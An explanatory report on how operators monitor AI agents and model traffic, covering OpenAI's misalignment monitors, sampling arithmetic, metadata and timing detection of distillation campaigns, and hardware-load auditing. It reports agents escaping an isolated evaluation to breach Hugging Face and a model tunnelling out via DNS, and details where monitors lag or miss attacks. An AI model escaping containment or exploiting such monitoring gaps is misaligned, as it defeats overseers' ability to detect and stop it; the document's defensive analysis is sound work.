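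A sent email usually cannot be recalled, but the operator can hold outgoing mail for a minute, or leave a payment pending, while the agent carries on with other work. A verdict that takes 20 seconds then arrives before the action becomes irreversible. This helps only when the agent's next step does not depend on the email or payment having gone through.

Late checks are much more useful against a slow intrusion. An intruder who has to find a weakness, obtain credentials and move between machines takes many steps, and the early ones may do little damage. The operator can still prevent most of the harm if the exposure window is shorter than the time between the first suspicious step and the first irreversible one.

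### OpenAI's detection times

An intrusion of this kind happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* dates the first escape attempts to 9 July and the breach to 11–13 July. OpenAI's employees found clues in internal logs on 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Some of the evidence had presumably been in the logs for more than a week. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in those tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

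OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the monitoring system that the company has since expanded. OpenAI uses it mainly on its own traffic, so it is not an external monitor, but the checks run asynchronously and face the same delays. The system has four layers, and Diario TI describes what each one does:

- Probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
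- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- An investigating agent can read the agent's whole history and run code to reconstruct what happened.
- For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other machine records before it alerts a person.

Asynchronous checks help OpenAI avoid a problem that most operators do not face. If training penalises a model whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the misconduct and continue it. When a training sample triggers the monitors, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in the training data.

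OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face in the recording. OpenAI said it believed its staff would have had time to interrupt the activity, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

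The replay shows that the current monitors can recognise this behaviour, but it is weaker evidence than a live detection would be. OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and knew what the recording contained. The recorded agents could not react to an intervention, and no employee had to notice the alert among others and decide what to do. OpenAI also ran the test itself, and Diario TI found no published detection rates or independent validation.

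A real incident tested the system in September, when a model in a training run used DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused this type of training for its most advanced models, for 11 days according to The Tribune. This is better evidence than the replay because people had to respond to a real alert, but it is only one success and doesn't show how many incidents the monitors missed.

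Part of the delay comes from when the reviewer model runs. For advanced training runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. An agent can work for a long time within one turn, so this schedule does not cap the exposure window. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

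Waiting for a person to respond adds more delay. Diario TI reports that, because of false alarms, OpenAI pages responders at any hour only for alerts from its most advanced training runs. Alerts from other traffic reach responders only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched them off for internal Codex use. The Hugging Face incident began in an evaluation. If evaluations fall under the working-hours rule, an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, about twice the lead that the monitors gained in the replay. OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

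Stopping the model takes much less time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has an identifier, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before generating more output. When a monitor asks Control Room to end a job, later requests from that job fail. A cache of recent permissions causes the 35-second delay, which OpenAI is trying to reduce to zero. The system fails closed, so if Control Room itself fails, all research jobs lose access to their models.

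OpenAI also runs a version of the monitoring on customers' traffic, for tool use by models that cross its critical threshold for hacking ability. This is closer to external monitoring, although OpenAI also runs the model. According to Diario TI, this version can pause a conversation and alert business customers through a webhook, but it does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. A customer alerted at night needs its own staff or software to revoke credentials or cancel payments, because pausing the conversation does not undo the tool calls the agent has already made.

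## Checks on part of a conversation

A monitor may check only part of a conversation, either because the operator leaves the rest out of the callout or mirrored copy, or because the monitor ignores it. Suppose a manufacturer's office agent is allowed to send customers the public price list but not the company's internal costs. Dana, a buyer at a customer called Brightwater, asks for current prices, and an employee tells the agent to answer her.

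| What the monitor receives | A breach it can see | A breach it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| One message to the agent | The employee asks the agent to send Dana the internal costs | The employee asks for "the price file" and the agent picks the cost file |
| One reply | The reply tells Dana what a part costs to make | The reply says only that a file is attached, and the file contains the costs |
| One proposed tool call | The call attaches "internal_costs.xlsx" to an email to Dana | The call attaches "prices.xlsx", into which an earlier step copied the costs |
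| A redacted transcript | The agent sends a customer a document labelled "internal costs" | The email quotes costs instead of prices, but every figure now reads "[AMOUNT]" |
| A summary | The summary records that the agent emailed the costs to a customer | The summary mentions the price list and omits a second attachment |
| A random sample of sessions | A breach that appears in a sampled session | A breach in any other session |

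The monitor needs both the information that left the company and the identity of the recipient. A message to the agent shows what somebody asked for, not what the agent did. The tool call is more informative, but the tool's name alone ("Send email") is the same for the permitted email and the forbidden one. Sending the monitor more text doesn't always help. Ten more chat messages might not reveal the copied costs, whereas a confidentiality label on "prices.xlsx" would.

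### The same address in two contexts

Suppose Brightwater is also the manufacturer's partner in a joint project, under an agreement that lets Dana see the internal costs. The agent is then allowed to email her the cost file as part of the project, but not in answer to a customer's price enquiry. The two tool calls can have the same function, address and attachment. A monitor that sees only the tool call would then give both emails the same verdict and be wrong about one.

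Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, the address alone is not enough to judge whether an email is appropriate. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the five features the theory uses to describe a flow of information: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the condition under which it is sent. All five must fit the norms of the context. The two emails to Dana differ only in the condition. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) treats recipients who have a legitimate role in another context but not in the current one as a separate case, in which the right response is to withhold the information.

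*MobileGrail* (2026) presents a checker for agents that operate phone apps and tests it on 35 pairs of cases. In each pair, the agent takes the same action, once with the user's authorisation and once without, and the checker has to allow the first and block the second. The checker got both cases right in 22 pairs when it had a running record of the task, but in only 7 when the part describing the task's context was removed. Random guessing would get about nine pairs right. Removing the context also raised the false-positive rate from 20.5% to 31.9%. The sample is small, and the researchers trained each version of the checker separately, but the result is what one would expect if the action itself doesn't show whether the user authorised it.

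Other parts of the input matter less, or even do harm. *ToolRosetta* (2026) removes the agent's stated reasoning from what several checkers receive. On AgentDojo, Claude then blocked 3.2 percentage points fewer harmless calls and caught just as many harmful ones, because the reasoning had repeated the attacker's planted instruction. AgentDoG instead blocked 11.9 points more harmless calls. In a test where the user's own request was malicious, removing the reasoning lowered Gemini's recall by 4.4 points, but only when Gemini did not see the request either. An operator who wants to share less may be able to drop one field if another carries the same information, but has to test this with the checker in use.

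### Single messages and whole conversations

Moderators of chat between people face the same problem. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) notes that a message on the gaming platform can be harmless or part of an adult's grooming of a child, depending on the messages around it. The researchers grouped the chat into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each before labelling it.

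*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines a type of harm that checks on single messages miss. In these cases, the session as a whole breaks a policy, every turn scores below the alarm threshold when judged alone, and a score that accounts for the history crosses its own threshold. The researchers generated 1,200 conversations of eight user turns each, half harmful and half harmless, on matching topics. On the 240 held out for testing, GPT-4o-mini reached an AUROC of 1.000 when it read the full transcripts. A score for how far each turn had drifted from the opening topic reached 0.553, barely better than guessing.

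That gap is between two different detectors, a language model and a measure of topic drift, so it doesn't measure the effect of seeing the whole conversation. Nobody tested GPT-4o-mini on one message at a time. The synthetic conversations were also easy for any checker that read them in full. Llama Guard 3 had the whole transcript in both cases, but scored close to 1.0 on the synthetic conversations and only 0.695 on attacks written by people.

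Test data can give conversation-level checks a false advantage. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, an older test set, every harmful conversation had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn, so a program that only counted turns would get a perfect score.

*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) compared checkers trained on whole conversations with checkers trained on the user's messages alone. The test set contained 2,037 conversations in which a user tries to lead a model into harmful answers. The table gives the recall of each checker, using the best of three text formats for those trained on the user's messages alone.

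| Checker | Whole conversation | User's messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.5% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% |

Dropping the replies cut the input from about 3,100 tokens to 175. This seems to have ruined one checker, weakened another and greatly improved the third, but the retraining and the format also affected the results. For example, Qwen3Guard caught 93.8% of the attacks when the messages came as a bulleted list and 33.6% when they came as a numbered list. Recall alone is also weak evidence here, since a checker that flags everything would score 100%. For the office agent, the shortened input would leave out the reply in which the agent quotes the costs.

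A monitor can also get some context by checking each reply together with its prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid people to attack two systems at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One system checked prompts and replies separately, and the other read each reply alongside its prompt. The attackers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the first and 2 in 226,000 queries to the second, or 0.019 and 0.009 per thousand. This is weak evidence for reading replies in context. If the second system had been no better than the first, about four failures would have been expected, and two or fewer would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The difference could also reflect other factors, since the systems guarded different models and the second used a larger model to check replies, which made it about 50% more expensive.

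*RealHarm* (2025) tested ten moderation systems on real failures of deployed chatbots. It gave the conversation to systems that accept one and single messages to the rest, so its results compare products rather than amounts of context. None of these four studies tested the same checker on the same conversations with and without their history, so it is still unknown how much detection an operator loses by sending single messages.

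### Redacted transcripts and summaries

Redaction can remove facts that a rule depends on. If software replaces every address with "[EMAIL]", the monitor cannot determine whether the cost file went to Dana or to a colleague. Labels that give a role or a type, such as "[CUSTOMER_1]" and "[UNIT_COST]", can preserve the distinction. The same label has to stand for the same person throughout, so that the monitor can check whether the recipient is the person who asked. The monitor relies on the operator's labels, so it will approve the email if the redaction software labels a cost as a price.

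Researchers have mostly measured how well redaction removes personal data. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares four designs on a task that turns résumés into profiles. Matching fixed patterns caught 88.9% of the personal data and missed every name not known in advance. The other three designs caught all of it and kept all the business terms, and the fastest took a median of 13 milliseconds. *Redakto* (2026) measures how useful text remains for other tasks after different kinds of masking, including meaningful labels and random substitutes. Neither paper tests how many violations a monitor still catches after redaction, and published measurements of this seem to be lacking. An operator could measure this itself by running the same checker on labelled transcripts before and after redaction and counting the verdicts that change.

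A summary cuts more text, but whoever writes it chooses which facts to include. OpenAI gives ChatGPT short safety summaries of a user's earlier conversations in cases that involve suicide, self-harm or harm to others. In more than 4,000 of the company's own evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. According to NeuronFeed, safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to about 30% or from 50% to 76%. The summaries also help the model answer rather than help a monitor find a breach.

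Factual accuracy matters more to a monitor. A summary can be relevant and fluent but wrong, for example if "price list" appears in place of the cost file the agent sent. An agent that writes its own summary may well repeat the confusion that caused the breach. Omissions are easier to notice in a record with fixed fields, such as the requester, the permitted documents, the attachments and the recipients. *MobileGrail* offers some support for this. Its checker performed significantly worse, and its outputs grew 60% longer, when the researchers replaced the structured task context with a free-form summary.

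### Reviewing a sample of sessions

Suppose *v* sessions each contain a violation, the operator sends each session to the monitor with probability *p*, and the monitor recognises a violation with probability *r*. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *pr*)^*v*

With a 1% sample, 100 violations and perfect recognition, the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. On average, the monitor finds one violation. If it recognises only half of the violations it reviews, the chance falls to 39%. Reaching 95% with perfect recognition takes 299 violations. The formula assumes the violations are in separate sessions. If the agent sends all 100 forbidden emails in one long session, the chance is 1%.

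Traffic can still contain breaches when a sample of it shows none. If the monitor reviews 1,000 of 100,000 sessions and finds no breaches, about 300 sessions (0.3%) could still contain one. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 would include no breaches about 5% of the time.

The operator can find more violations by reviewing suspicious sessions more often. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions contain violations, and a classifier flags 200 sessions, 60 of them correctly. A random sample of 100 sessions would contain one violation on average, while a sample of 90 flagged sessions and 10 others would contain about 27. But the second sample gives a poor estimate of how many violations the classifier misses, because each of the 10 unflagged sessions represents 980. One violation among them would suggest 980 missed violations, and none would suggest zero. Because the best sample for catching violations is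 a bad one for counting them, and vice versa, the operator has to decide which it wants to do.

### Harm spread over several sessions

A monitor can detect some harms only by reading several sessions together. Dana might learn a little about the manufacturer's margins in each of five conversations and then be able to estimate its internal costs, although no reply states them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes the same pattern for violence, where a single message may seem harmless but a series of conversations is worrying. Such harm can also occur without bad intent. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes systems for therapy and schools that drift into unsuitable roles even though each reply is acceptable.

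To find such harm, the monitor needs a stable identifier that links the sessions and some stored information about each one. Account and timing data can link some sessions without the text. A 1% random sample of conversations is almost useless for this purpose, because the chance that it includes all five of Dana's is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. An operator should instead sample accounts and review every session from each selected account.

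Giving a monitor more history does not guarantee better detection. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) cites an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an AI system spread harmful changes over several contributions to a software project. Monitors that only received more of the history remained easy to evade. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious connections reduced the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%.

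### When one transcript cannot give the answer

Even a complete transcript may lack the evidence needed for a verdict. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model judged whether an agent had cheated on a test by manipulating its score. The model received the task, the transcript and the result, but no records from the machine that ran the test. It missed 65% of the cheating and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than guessing.

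Xu examines a harder case, in which one customer's private data changes another customer's answer. Suppose Brightwater and its rival Northfield have each negotiated a discount. Dana asks for Brightwater's discount, and the agent answers "12%". If a software error fetched Northfield's discount instead, the agent has leaked private data, but the transcript looks the same as if the answer were correct. Brightwater's answer must not depend on Northfield's data. To test this, the operator can repeat Dana's request with a different discount in Northfield's record and see whether the answer changes.

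The mathematics sets a limit for any monitor that reads one transcript. Let *P*₀ be the distribution of transcripts without a leak and *P*₁ the distribution with one. If the monitor approves the transcripts in a set *A*, its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on clean and leaking cases, is

½[*P*₀(*A*) + 1 − *P*₁(*A*)] = ½ + ½[*P*₀(*A*) − *P*₁(*A*)] ≤ ½ + ½ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. If leaking and clean transcripts look exactly alike, TV is 0 and no monitor can beat 50%. If 40% of leaks are unmistakable and the rest look like clean transcripts, the limit is 70%.

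Xu tested nine models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 40 kinds of personal data. Each kind had four equally plausible values, and Xu randomly assigned one to the customer. The table shows the average balanced accuracy. The last row covers only six of the models.

| What the monitor received | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
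| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One transcript and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

Asking a model to imagine the second run did not help, because its guess matched the real run only 1.2% of the time. The last row suggests that an operator who can look up Brightwater's discount and tell the monitor what to compare does not need to run the request twice.

The models also missed leaks that were visible in a single transcript. When the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address, a 20-line program caught every case, while the models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence about what to check raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8% for the seven models that Xu retested. Newer models may need less help with this, but even a better model cannot exceed the 50% limit when the transcripts are identical.

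Comparing repeated runs is less reliable on real replies because their wording varies from run to run. A monitor that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value, but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of those other leaks, but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies. Xu's sessions were mostly artificial, although the method gave similar results on output from a real caching bug in model-serving software.

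An external monitor cannot make this comparison from a mirrored copy, because the copy records only one run. The operator has to change another customer's data in a test environment, repeat the request there, and prevent the second run from emailing Dana again.

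## Checks on metadata and machine activity

If the manufacturer sends the monitor no text, the monitor might still learn that the office agent called "Send email" at 10:14, 40 seconds after a message from an employee's account, with an attachment of 48 kilobytes. Sending either the price list or the cost file could produce that record. If the agent sent 400 such emails overnight, the monitor could tell that something unusual was happening, but not what the emails said.

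Metadata is better for finding patterns of use across many requests than for working out what one request means. Telemetry is a partial exception, because a processor's load depends on the text it processes.

| Signal | Pattern it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request volume | An account sends 100 times its usual traffic | Whether the cause is an attack or a product launch |
| Account links | Several accounts use one payment card | Whether the owner is a fraudster or a company |
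| Timing | Accounts take turns, as if one program ran them | What the program is for |
| Length | A reply is far longer than usual for the task | Whether the extra text is a leak |
| Tool sequence | An agent exports a database, then sends an email | Which records it sent, and to whom |
| Hardware load | A prompt uses the model's parts in an unusual way | What the prompt asked for |

Many operators could supply some of this without building anything new. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) covers eleven gateways and cloud platforms, at least six of which can record the time, caller and model of each request without its text. The gateways LiteLLM and OpenRouter do so by default. As the paper's title suggests, these records carry their own privacy risk.

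### Volume and account links

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly training their models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the evidence included synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, which would be visible in records of the model each account used.

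Anthropic's example of the prompts involved asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights based on real data. One such request would raise little concern, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts are suspicious. However, Anthropic could read the prompts and see that they were repetitive, so the case doesn't show how well metadata would have worked alone.

The volume per account varies widely between campaigns. According to ThePrint, Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba a campaign that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account, which a daily limit might catch. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic said that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. Each account averaged fewer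 than six requests a day, no more than an ordinary user might send, so a monitor could find such a campaign only by linking the accounts.

### Timing across accounts

Payment records cannot link accounts that a campaign bought or stole separately. Content checks can miss them too. In an earlier study by the independent researcher Khilar, a content check identified only 12–31% of a campaign's accounts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tests whether the start and finish times of requests can reveal the rest.

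A copying campaign typically runs a fixed number of programs, called workers. Each worker sends a request, waits for the full answer and then sends the next. Code called a dispatcher chooses the account for each request. If eight workers share 40 accounts, at most eight requests are in progress at any moment, and when one account stops sending requests, another soon starts. Forty independent users would not take turns like this, so their total activity would fluctuate more.

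Khilar measures this with a ratio. Let *X*ᵢ be the number of requests that account *i* has in progress, and *N* the total over all the accounts in a group. Then

*R* = Var(*N*) / Σ Var(*X*ᵢ)

For independent accounts, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, so *R* is 1. If *K* workers are each busy a fraction *p* of the time and pick among *M* accounts at random,

*R* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/*M*)

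With 40 accounts and workers that are busy 80% of the time, *R* is about 0.2, so the total varies only a fifth as much as it would for independent users. Other dispatchers leave different traces. For example, if the workers go through one shared list of accounts in order, neighboring accounts tend to be busy at overlapping times.

The method's main use is to extend a list of suspect accounts. It starts from a few accounts that a reliable alarm, such as a content check, has identified. It then scores every other account in three ways: whether it is busy when the known accounts are idle, whether its requests start just after theirs end, and whether it is busy at the same moments. The method chooses among the three scores by hiding each known account in turn and testing which score ranks the hidden accounts highest.

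Khilar tested this on live traffic from simulated users and on three one-hour samples of logs from Chutes, a public service that runs AI models. Since nobody knew which Chutes accounts belonged to campaigns, Khilar added simulated campaigns to those logs. The method started with 20% of a campaign's accounts and had to find the others among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts. It reached an AUROC of 0.94–1.00 within 20 minutes for four kinds of dispatcher. On the simulated users' traffic, which had 742 accounts, it reached 0.92–1.00 for the same four kinds but only 0.64–0.81 for several others.

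Many innocent accounts can rank near the top of the list even when the AUROC is high. In an earlier live test, the AUROC was 0.97 for a campaign that picked accounts at random. When Khilar took as many top-ranked accounts as the campaign contained, 72% of them belonged to it. If an operator had closed them all, 28% of the closed accounts would have been innocent.

Searching without any known accounts was much less successful, and did not find the simulated campaign in any of the three samples of Chutes traffic. It did find a real group of 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour. Random assignment would produce a spread this narrow with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, so one program was almost certainly distributing the requests in turn. Khilar could not determine who ran the group or whether it was doing anything wrong, and sharing accounts in this way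 may be allowed on Chutes.

Khilar wrote down 68 predictions before the experiments and reports every failure. Of the predictions, 52 held. In one failure, the threshold for an unusual timing pattern worked in one hour of heavy traffic but gave too many alarms in another, so operators would have to set it from their own past traffic.

The tests have other limits. Khilar designed all the known campaigns, and each sample of real traffic lasted only an hour. Some campaigns also produce the same timestamps as independent users, so no timing test can distinguish them. An external monitor would need the start and finish times of requests from many accounts. The operator could replace account names with pseudonyms, as long as each account kept the same pseudonym.

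The most important limit is that a shared dispatcher is not evidence of copying. Khilar's live tests included an honest company that spread its work over ten accounts, and the method linked those accounts perfectly. If a search finds *c* campaigns and *b* honest groups that share accounts, its precision is

*c* / (*c* + *b*)

If there are ten honest groups for every campaign, only 9% of the groups found are campaigns. Starting with accounts that a content check has linked to copying avoids much of this problem, because there is already evidence of what those accounts are doing.

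### Tool names, lengths and the random split

Detecting whether an attacker has manipulated one agent's session is harder. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares what detectors can learn from metadata and from content. Its main dataset has 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks such as managing files and setting alarms. The attacked sessions contain altered tool-call arguments, falsified tool responses, or both.

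The metadata consisted of each tool's name, the length of its response and a hash (a number computed from the text) of its arguments. The content version used the text of the arguments and responses, converted into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Zavrak trained detectors on each version and tested them in two ways. The table gives their AUROC.

| What the detector received | Same tasks in training and testing | Tasks kept apart |
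|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The middle column comes from a random split, in which sessions of the same task can appear in both the training and test data. Suppose one task always uses a calendar tool and then an alarm tool, and 48 of its 50 training sessions contain attacks. A detector can learn to label sessions with this pair of tools as attacks and score well on test sessions of the same task. But it has learned to recognise the task, and the pair of tools would not help it detect an attack on a different task.

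Zavrak therefore used 70% of the tasks for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. On the unseen test tasks, the metadata detector lost most of its apparent ability to detect. Its results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.106 over three runs, so a single run could easily have scored close to chance. An operator who buys a metadata detector should ask whether the vendor tested it on tasks absent from its training data.

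Metadata did badly because the attacks mostly left the tools and their order unchanged. In the manufacturer's case, an attacker might replace the price list with the cost file in a call to "Send email". The hash would change, but it would also change if the agent attached next month's price list. Small changes were hard to detect even when the detector could read the text. In one run, a content detector caught 87% of attacks that altered both arguments and responses, but only 37% of those that altered arguments alone.

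The gap between metadata and content may be smaller than the table suggests. All the attacks in this dataset targeted one model, while the benign sessions came from eight, so the content detector may have learned that model's writing style as well as the signs of an attack. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, a content detector reached only 0.762. Zavrak also gave the metadata detector no times or account data. The study is good evidence that tool names, hashes and lengths are not enough to detect these attacks, but it did not test the signals that Khilar used.

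The detector works on the complete record of a session, so it cannot evaluate a tool call before the call runs. Zavrak proposes it for audits and investigations, where it would serve as a log review.

### Reading the load on the processor

Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ROUTESCAN*, present a way to judge a single prompt without its text. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which divide parts of their computation among many subnetworks called experts. Different prompts use different experts, and this affects the work that the graphics processor does. RouteScan turns these differences into a risk score:

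1. The model reads the whole prompt before it starts to write. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends every token to a few of that layer's experts.
2. The processor starts more threads, which are small units of parallel work, for an expert that receives more tokens. The provider records the number of threads for each expert.
3. RouteScan divides each expert's count by the total for the layer, so that a long prompt does not stand out just because it is long. It also calculates how widely the work spreads across the experts.
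4. It selects the measurements that best separate harmful from harmless prompts across several collections of examples, and gives less weight to those that work only for some.
5. A linear detector multiplies each selected measurement by a learned weight and adds up the results. A final formula converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as harmful.

For the spread in step 3, RouteScan uses the effective number of experts. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the work that goes to expert *i*, this number is

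exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

If two experts each get half of the work, the effective number of experts is 2. If one gets 90% and the other 10%, it is about 1.4, even though the prompt uses two experts in both cases.

The auditor, which could be a regulator, receives only these measurements and some information needed for the audit. It does not see the prompt, the reply or the model's internal values. It needs labelled examples to train the detector, and gets them by running known harmful and harmless prompts in a controlled setting.

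Lv and colleagues tested RouteScan on four open models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, GPT-OSS-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B-0125-Instruct, each on two types of graphics processor. They trained the detector on several collections of harmful prompts and tested it on another left out of training. The AUROC ranged from 0.919 to 0.999, and accuracy at the fixed threshold of 0.5 ranged from 85% to 98%.

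They also tested two of the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They trained the detector on prompts made with one jailbreak technique and tested it on prompts made with two others. The AUROC was at least 0.954, but accuracy was only 85% in the hardest case. The detector still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones in that case, but the old threshold did not suit the new prompts.

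These are strong results for a detector that sees no text, but the harmless test prompts were unusual. The researchers made them by replacing the dangerous words in the harmful prompts with safe ones, which prevented the detector from relying on sentence structure. Ordinary traffic is mostly things like emails, code and homework questions, so the tests do not measure the false alarm rate an operator could expect. The detector may also respond to dangerous subjects rather than harmful intent, so it might not distinguish a novelist from a poisoner who asks about the same poison in almost the same words.

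RouteScan depends on the provider to collect the thread counts, match them to requests and pass them on unaltered, and the auditor has no independent way to check them. Matching may be difficult because commercial services often process several users' requests together, and the threads for one expert then serve all of them. The auditor would also need to retrain or at least recalibrate the detector for a different model. The provider could read the prompts itself, so the method is useful mainly when an outside auditor must not see them.

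Lv and colleagues also tested how much private information the measurements reveal. They turned synthetic clinical notes into medical prompts and trained an attacker to reconstruct the prompts from the measurements. The attacker recovered no exact names, dates, conditions or other sensitive details, and its reconstructions shared little wording with the originals. A language model checked 54 of the reconstructions and found no exact sensitive fact in any of them.

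The researchers then tried to infer broader facts about prompts involving types of medical situation that were absent from the training data. The measurements gave no useful indication of whether a condition was severe or recent, but they weakly indicated whether a prompt concerned cancer (AUROC 0.746). When the attacker was at least 90% confident that a prompt was about cancer, it was right 52% of the time, compared with 31% for prompts chosen at random. A stronger attacker might learn more. Some leakage is hard to avoid, because measurements that can reveal whether a prompt is harmful must carry some information about its content.

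### When violations are rare

A detector's precision falls as violations become rarer. Suppose a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate checks one million sessions, of which 100 contain violations. It correctly flags 90 of those and falsely flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions, so only about 0.9% of its 10,089 alarms are correct. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 840 hours to review them all.

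In general, if a share π of sessions contain violations, the recall is *r* and the false-positive rate is *f*,

precision = π*r* / [π*r* + (1 − π)*f*]

In this example, π is 0.0001. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Raising the recall to 100% would add only ten true alarms and leave all 9,999 false ones.

The table applies other rates to the same million sessions. The third row uses the 92.7% recall and 7.1% false-positive rate that Zavrak measured for one of the best detectors, which had access to the text. The last row assumes that a second check examines every session the first one flagged, that it is as accurate as the check in the example, and that the two checks' errors are independent.

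| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 1% false positives | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 90% recall, 0.1% false positives | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Zavrak's content detector | 93 | 70,993 | 0.13% |
| Two independent checks in a row | 81 | 100 | 45% |

In Zavrak's dataset, where 86% of the sessions contained attacks, the detector in the third row would have a precision of about 99%, compared with 0.13% here.

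Running a second check after the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. A second detector that uses the same timestamps may well flag the same honest company. Checking the text is more likely to show what the company is doing.

Starting from known accounts also helps because it makes what the monitor is looking for less rare. Suppose an operator has identified 8 of a campaign's 40 accounts, and the other 32 are among 734 remaining accounts. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 29 true alarms and 7 false ones, though the same detector would be nearly useless on the million sessions.

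### What a flag can justify

Sometimes metadata alone is enough to prove that someone has broken a rule, such as when an account limited to 1,000 requests a day sends 1,500, or an agent calls a tool it has no permission to use. The operator can enforce such rules automatically if the records are correct.

In other cases, a flag mainly justifies looking for more evidence. The operator could send only the text of the 10,089 flagged sessions to a content check and withhold the other 99%, but this would still expose 9,999 harmless sessions. If the text is too sensitive to share, the operator can have its own staff review it, or start with the highest-scoring sessions.

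A flag can also justify a mild, easily reversed measure, such as a lower limit on requests or a check of the account's payment details. Closing accounts is much harder to defend. If each session in the example came from a different account, closing every flagged account would shut out 111 innocent users for each guilty one.

For groups of accounts that share a dispatcher, Khilar recommends using timing to prioritize investigations and add to a list of suspects, but advises against automatic enforcement. The operator can ask the account holders why their accounts act together. An honest company can usually show that it owns the accounts and explain what work it spreads across them.

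## Checks on encrypted text and inside protected hardware

Limiting a monitor to metadata keeps the conversation private but withholds most of what the monitor needs to judge a single email. Two other techniques let the monitor's computers process the conversation while hiding it from the monitor's staff. Homomorphic encryption lets the computers work on encrypted numbers without ever holding the key, while protected hardware lets them decrypt the text inside a part of the machine that its owner cannot inspect.

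### Adding and multiplying encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the secret key can read it.

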